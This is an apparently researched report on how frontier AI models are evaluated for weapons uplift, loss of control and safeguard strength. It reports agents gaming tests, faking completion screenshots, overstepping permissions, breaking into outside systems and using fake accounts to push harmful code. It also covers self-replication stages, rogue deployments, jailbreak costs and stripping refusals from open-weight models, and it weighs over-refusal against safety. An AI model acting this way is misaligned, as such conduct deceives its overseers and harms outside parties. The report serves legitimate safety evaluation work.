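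Other studies of written work have had mixed results. In early 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* found that GPT-4 only mildly improved accuracy and completeness. A RAND study of models from summer 2023 found that using them made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. More recently, Scale AI and SecureBio gave people ten tasks from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

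### The wet-lab trial

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real biological materials. The most informative study of novices in a wet lab is a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

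The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, three of which together represented the core of making a virus. They used a harmless stand-in virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

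Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the results are compatible with a rate between about 2% and 17% with AI. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one.

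The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on one basic task, which 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without. This narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.
- The AI group finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.
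- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability of any benefit at about 85%.

The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The data on intermediate steps are more persuasive because they point the same way at almost every step. However, one person's steps aren't independent, since someone who gets further at the start is more likely to reach the later ones.

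Participants with and without access to AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, those with access came to see AI as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for others, and novices were unlikely to notice.

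### Why the two results are compatible

The UK study measured whether people could write a feasible plan, while the wet-lab trial measured whether they could carry out the work. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 20% to 54%, only one in ten people with a feasible plan can complete the physical work, and no one without such a plan succeeds. Overall success then rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that means one or two successes without AI and about four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

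The wet-lab result shows that the 4.7 figure doesn't carry over directly to the whole job. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, and around 19 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did.

UK AISI also reports from its internal studies that novices using a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder in the lab. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded in the task the researchers could best analyse.

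### Why such trials are difficult

Low success rates make it hard for even a large trial to detect a difference between groups. Hong and colleagues designed their trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

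Most studies are smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies of uplift in biology and other fields, and the median study had 110 participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot, concludes that researchers should give up on statistical tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. Such description helps, as the step-by-step data in the larger trial show, but it can't by itself give developers the estimate of effect size they need to decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

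The tasks have to be harmless, so it is unclear how well they represent the work of making a real weapon. The wet-lab trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and let them do the tasks separately. A real novice would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the stages together. Paskov and colleagues also point out that a study can follow only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so finding no uplift on one route is weak evidence about the others.

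Participants differ from attackers too. They are usually students or other volunteers, and some will try less hard than a motivated attacker would. Results also depend on how well participants use AI. Everyone in the wet-lab trial had four hours of training in using models, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. People will probably get better at using models, so a trial that accurately measures what novices do with a model today may underestimate what they will do with the same model in two years.

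Keeping AI away from the comparison group is harder than withholding a drug. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, adds that participants who know each other may share what they have learned. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers, and only four people in the internet group later admitted to occasional use. Researchers suggested to Paskov and colleagues that one remedy is an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

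The model can also change during the study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. In the wet-lab trial, GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by April SecureBio was testing a newer model, GPT-5.5.

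Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far too little time for a trial like this. METR published a proposal by one of the trial's authors to run large trials about every six months, alongside quick exams for each new model. The trials would show what the exam scores mean in practice. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT. But much of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The proposal works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw one if a later trial reveals a problem.

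### Chemical weapons

Public evaluations of chemical risk mostly consist of exams and planning studies. Models had passed expert level on UK AISI's chemistry exam by 2025, though by a smaller margin than in biology. The institute also has chemistry troubleshooting questions, on which experts scored 38%. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark is another exam.

The most detailed human study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon and a company called Nemesys Insights. The researchers gave planning exercises on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to 527 people with a little scientific education. The chemical exercise had three groups of about 45. One planned with a search engine, one with an unreleased model, and one with a search engine on the first day, then revised the plan with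 the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The specialists rated the model's chemical instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, but the plans were no better scientifically than those from people with a search engine. People who revised an existing plan with the model improved its non-scientific parts, but not enough to count as "material uplift" under the study's rules. The biology exercise showed no material uplift either. Only the radiological exercise did, and Amazon says it added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

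A gain met the standard only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people started from scratch and when they revised a plan. These strict rules make false alarms unlikely, but a model that helped greatly with new plans and hardly at all with revisions would not have met the standard. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists' estimates of whether they would work are untested. A developer ran the study, presumably on its own model, so independent repetition would be especially valuable.

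Developers often report chemistry together with biology, which can make the chemical evidence look stronger than it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a combined "Biological and Chemical" heading, but nearly all the tests under it are biological, including those by SecureBio and CAISI. OpenAI also assigns one capability level to both fields, and treats GPT-5.6 Sol as "High".

One likely reason for the imbalance is that an infection can spread far beyond the people first exposed, so researchers worried about the worst outcomes have concentrated on biology. Specialist evaluators have done the same, and SecureBio has no real counterpart in chemistry. Secrecy probably contributes too. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks in both fields, and a chemistry question realistic enough to be a good test could reveal part of the answer to a dangerous problem. Outsiders therefore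 can't easily tell whether evaluators have done little chemical testing or have kept the results private.

### Do exam results justify precautions?

Some researchers think the knowledge models already have is reason enough to act. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. In its article, METR makes the more cautious case that exams can no longer show that a model is safe, that good safeguards take months to build, and that a developer who waits for a trial to find serious uplift will be too late.

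Others think that materials and hands-on skill are still the main barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI mainly gives lone actors information and troubleshooting help, and that they remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. The wet-lab trial supports this view. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, and the median among virologists was 40%, but only 5.2% finished.

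When the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said their estimate would rise to about 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. Their response seems reasonable. The trial is evidence that the risk is somewhat lower, but much of the risk comes from things the trial didn't measure.

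The case for precautions doesn't depend on Brent and McKelvey's stronger claim. Safeguards on a closed model do little harm compared with an epidemic, and a developer can loosen them later if the danger turns out to be small. However, a model that refuses too much is less useful to the many scientists with good reasons to ask. The evidence that hands-on work is a barrier is a good argument against treating a high exam score as proof of an emergency, and against restrictions that would seriously hold back ordinary research. But it only weakly supports having no safeguards, since the trial used models that are now more than a year old.

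The barrier also protects least against people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that a modest improvement could matter more for a well-resourced team than a large one would for a novice. SecureBio's biologists were most concerned about help to experts for similar reasons. The wet-lab trial couldn't test this because it deliberately excluded experienced people. A trial with skilled teams would be more relevant, but such teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research would need much closer oversight.

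## How do evaluators judge whether a model might act against its operators?

Tests of hacking and weapons knowledge mostly address cases in which a model helps a person who wants to do harm, but loss of control can happen without such a person. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it.

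Governments that treat loss of control over AI models as a security matter do so mainly because the worst case is so bad. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that the likelihood is uncertain but thinks a possible irreversible catastrophe deserves close attention. The US centre's mandate covers "demonstrable risks", and at the start of 2026 loss of control arguably wasn't one. UK AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves, or deliberately underperforming on tests, unless someone prompted them to. According to a literature review, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026) judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Bengio chaired that report, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations. The British and American governments may therefore have agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about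 whether to start testing before anyone had demonstrated the risk.

Waiting has become harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed break-ins by AI models. Those break-ins all began in hacking tests, so a government that tests only for hacking can still encounter loss of control.

Evaluators ask whether a model could do serious harm without anyone telling it to, and separately whether it tends to try. For example, UK AISI found that models can, on request, deliberately underperform on tests in subtle ways, which shows ability. By late 2025 it had not caught any model doing this unprompted, which would show a tendency. A model with the ability but not the tendency is safe only as long as its training has worked, and a tendency without the ability becomes dangerous once a more capable model replaces the current one.

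Early in 2026, METR studied whether internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their operators. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

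### Measuring ability

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. UK AISI's version for hacking tasks uses 80% instead. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results on software tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would be expected to fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour work week. If *k* is 1, the same model would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

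*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

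Estimates for long tasks have wide margins of error. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives several reasons: there were few very long tasks, the human times for them were more often guessed than measured, and the model was close to the top of the scale. If the estimate doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That roughly matches a working week, but the interval is so wide that many other trends would match too.

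The choice of tasks adds error that the interval may not capture. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied annual increase from tenfold to seventeenfold.

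Cheating by models has also begun to distort test results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it handled these runs. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do without cheating, but counting them as failures may understate it.

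A model's time horizon is better evidence of fast general progress than of how close the model is to escaping control, because even a precise estimate would miss some of the skills that matter most for loss of control. METR found that agents could do days or weeks of human work when success was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A model working against its operators would probably need all three skills.

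UK AISI's RepliBench tests the specific skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. They include passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later stages.

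To escape in reality, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without being detected. If each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents. But these results are more than a year old, and current models would almost certainly do better.

### Looking for the tendency

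Apollo Research, UK AISI and others test whether a model tends to misbehave by giving it a realistic job and a chance to deceive someone or exceed its permissions. For example, an agent might have to finish a set of accounts by the end of the day, but one file it needs is in a folder that its instructions put off limits, and the password is in plain view. The agent can report that it can't finish, or it can open the folder and then admit or hide what it did. Evaluators can vary the pressure and the supervision, because a model that breaks the rule only when nobody seems to be watching is more worrying than one that misunderstood the rule.

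OpenAI built a test along these lines after its models broke into Hugging Face. It reported that, given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI wrote the test knowing what the bad behaviour looked like, and could have trained the newer model to avoid that behaviour in particular. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

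Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6. In an online discussion of that result, *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment*, one contributor speculates that bad behaviour might emerge only from a particular combination of material in front of the model. A test could easily miss the combination. It could also miss behaviour that is merely rare. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a 95% upper limit on its failure rate *p* comes from

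(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million similar tasks in real use would include about 3,000 failures. This estimate assumes that real use resembles the trials and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

METR put little weight on benchmarks of this kind in its study of the four companies. It looked mostly at incidents from developers' public reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much the agent did to avoid detection. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to the advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its margin of error so its result wouldn't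 look suspiciously precise.

METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overreached to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring, although an agent can still do a lot of damage when it is only trying to finish a task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit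 of a narrow task. The incidents are ambiguous evidence of a harmful tendency, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may also believe that its targets are fake.

During one of UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 wanted a real software developer to accept harmful code, and it applied pressure through fake accounts. Misconfiguration can't explain this, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

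Preparing for outside review helped to uncover one of Anthropic's four cases. While gathering material for METR, the company noticed that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI's inquiry found the escaped models had coordinated as a "collective".

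### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence on ability, tendency and safeguards into one argument. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". The company had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating because of the break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

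The argument consists of eight claims:

- One concerns ability. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't do much harm unnoticed.
- Four concern tendency. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It thinks that severe, hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.
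- Two concern safeguards. Anthropic thinks they would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind.
- The last is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR staff have since received, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes and did not alter METR's conclusions.

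METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

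METR had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February case on automated research despite finding much wrong with the argument for it. Both times, METR relied on the model's limited ability. It did so in February because its own tests and other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

A judgment that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops applying once models become more capable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could covertly cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a model would be severely misaligned, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model almost certainly has the ability, and nothing else improves, the risk rises to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a "low" rating for July's models is weak evidence about next year's.

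The limit already shows signs of weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded in August that the models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before. The case for low risk therefore depends increasingly on measuring ability accurately, and the newest models are becoming harder to measure.

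Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that anyone can cleanly check. This seems right about methods but a little too strong about claims in Anthropic's case, since its argument was clear enough for METR to accept the part about ability and still doubt much of the rest.

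## How are a model's safeguards against misuse tested?

A model that could help someone build a weapon adds little risk if it reliably refuses to do so. Evaluators therefore need to know both what a model can do and how easily someone could get it to do harm. The more capable the model, the more the case for releasing it depends on its resistance to misuse. For this reason, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls safeguards "a crucial component" of safe deployment.

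Evaluators use different configurations for capability and safeguard tests, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability and the safeguard results describe the product the public uses. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed US models, it tested the US models' capabilities without filters and other system-level safeguards, then used the public configuration for the safeguard tests. Every model kept its trained refusals throughout, so the capability scores could still be slightly too low for a model that refuses often.

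### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Early tests searched for words such as "sorry" to detect refusals, but a model can apologise and then comply. Evaluators now usually have other AI models grade the answers.

A model can comply without saying anything useful, so some tests also measure how detailed its answers are. CAISI lists keywords relevant to each request and calculates the percentage that appear in the answer.

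Other evaluators measure how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past them, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The expert time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak indicates how strong the safeguards are.

Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that a model wrongly refuses. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would look perfect, though it would be useless to a vaccine researcher or a security engineer.

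### FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The public version has 500 harmful prompts that experienced human testers wrote to get past safeguards. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. The benchmark leaves out hacking, partly because harmful hacking requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones.

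Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. One pair is about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston. The harmful prompt asks how the robbers could succeed against modern security, and the harmless one asks only what happened.

The testers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether the model's answer contains particular kinds of harmful content. Three AI judges from different developers vote on each question. An answer that gets a "yes" on two of five questions has a risk score of 40, and the model's overall score is the average across prompts. The judges agreed with human graders about 89% of the time.

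Knight and colleagues tested 26 models, and these four show the range:

| Model | Average risk score (0 to 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Models that gave fewer harmful answers generally refused more harmless requests, but the trade-off varied between models. OpenAI's o1 refused about a quarter as many harmless requests as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its risk score was less than eight points higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro did relatively badly on both measures, so its developer could presumably have improved one without making the other worse.

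Models with the same average risk score can differ in important ways. A score of 14 could mean that a model fully answered one harmful prompt in seven, or that it revealed a small piece of harmful information on most of them. FORTRESS also counts every question equally, although some disclosures are far more dangerous than others.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tried to fix the second problem. Their benchmark, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, gives each question a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3 according to severity. The risk score for one answer is

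risk = 100 × Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer contains the harmful content in question *i*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt has four questions with weights 1, 1, 2 and 3. An answer that reveals only the two least serious items scores 29, and one that reveals only the most serious item scores 43. With equal weights the scores would be 50 and 25, which puts the two answers in the opposite order. The weighted scores seem more meaningful, though they depend on the judgement of the Korean policy experts who set the severity levels.

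The Korean study also found that models consistently gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The difference seems to come partly from how the prompts were written, because it shrank or reversed when the researchers made the same requests directly. A safeguard score in one language is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in another.

### Newer FORTRESS scores

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds a private set of prompts, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a risk score of 13.4 ± 1.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 ± 1.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6 ± 1.9. The margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show which of the three has the strongest safeguards. Google's models have clearly improved since the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61.7 on the same leaderboard.

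Scale AI gives no over-refusal scores for these newer models, so it is less clear how the improvement affected legitimate users. Its scoring rules would also make such scores hard to interpret. If a developer's filter blocks a harmful prompt before the model can respond, the risk score for that prompt is zero. If the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI doesn't count it as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures, a problem that matters more as developers rely more on filters.

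The original prompts also date from spring 2025, and 500 of them are public, so developers may have trained newer models to refuse them. The private prompts reduce this problem. But all the prompts are single messages fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what failed and try something else.

### How much effort does it take to defeat a safeguard?

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute test safeguards by posing as attackers and adapting their attacks to each system. By late 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

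However, safeguards had become harder to defeat. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two systems, so it doesn't establish a general trend. The time taken also depends on the experts' skill and luck. But a plausible cause of the increase is that several developers had added layers of monitoring and training specifically against biological misuse.

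Safeguards improved much more slowly elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) estimated that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). The institute concluded that safeguards are strong mainly where developers have spent time and money on them.

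Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems, so an attack that once took hours of skilled work might now mostly require computing power.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than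 $14,000.

The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. A skilled attacker could probably succeed for less, so the $14,000 figure offers little reassurance. The differences between the four models are more informative, because all of them faced the same attacks.

An attacker can also choose which model to use. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of their 26 models gave to each prompt, the average risk score was 89, compared with 78 for the worst single model. Strong safeguards on one model therefore do little to stop an attacker who can use a poorly protected model that is equally capable. Weak safeguards are much more concerning on a model with strong scientific knowledge, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored every human expert on SecureBio's virology test.

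### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 show that results can depend heavily on the type of request. One test used 30 requests for help with hacking that was clearly malicious or unauthorised. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, which a compliance rate alone would not have shown.

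The second test used ten of ExploitBench's exploit-writing tasks. CAISI recorded how long each model continued before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, so it clearly doesn't refuse this kind of work as a rule. But ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

The two results are compatible because the ExploitBench tasks don't state a malicious purpose. A company testing its own software might make the same request, in which case refusing would be over-refusal. GLM-5.2 seems to respond mainly to stated intent, which provides little protection against someone who doesn't say why they want the exploit.

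GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not report how often any of the models refused legitimate requests, so the US models, which did better on this test, may also have refused some legitimate questions from ordinary biologists.

CAISI states that the biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A safeguard has failed if the model tries to help with a forbidden request, even if its answer is wrong. Checking answers for accuracy would also require scarce experts, and a list of correct answers to dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Capability tests are better for measuring what a model knows.

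Omitting accuracy limits what the results show about risk. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions and gets 30% of those answers right, while another answers 30 and gets 90% right. The first looks far worse on compliance, but it gives 24 correct answers and the second gives 27. Scoring answers for detail doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong answer can contain all the expected keywords. CAISI's biology result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more likely to answer than the US models, but not that it is more useful to someone planning an attack.

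### Removable safeguards in open-weight models

GLM-5.2's refusals matter less than a closed model's would, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them with further training. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that this is quick and cheap. Users can also run the model without filters or monitors. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users, or fix or recall copies people have already downloaded.

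CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only what a person can do by writing prompts. Prompt-based tests still have some value, since not every would-be attacker has the skill or patience to modify a model. Many people also use open-weight models through online services, which can add filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results may not apply to the service that the developer, Z.ai, offers.

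The same caution applies to FORTRESS scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 18.7 ± 1.8, only about five points worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. That score is for the model as its developer published it, and someone who removed the refusals would have a much more compliant model.

Capability tests of an open-weight model should therefore cover versions without refusals. UK AISI recommends giving auditors full access so they can retrain the model for harmful purposes and test the result. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals. This probably made little difference to the hacking scores, since the model never refused the exploit tasks. UK AISI likewise found that its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Removing refusals could make a larger difference in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some questions.

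A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection doesn't rely on refusals, which attackers can remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens. UK AISI describes this as more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

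Filtering may not work as well for specialised biological models. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that it was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect did not necessarily last when someone retrained them. Evaluators therefore also need to retrain a filtered model and test it again, or they could miss abilities that an attacker could restore. Preferably they would do this before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

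## How does the US government assess Chinese models?

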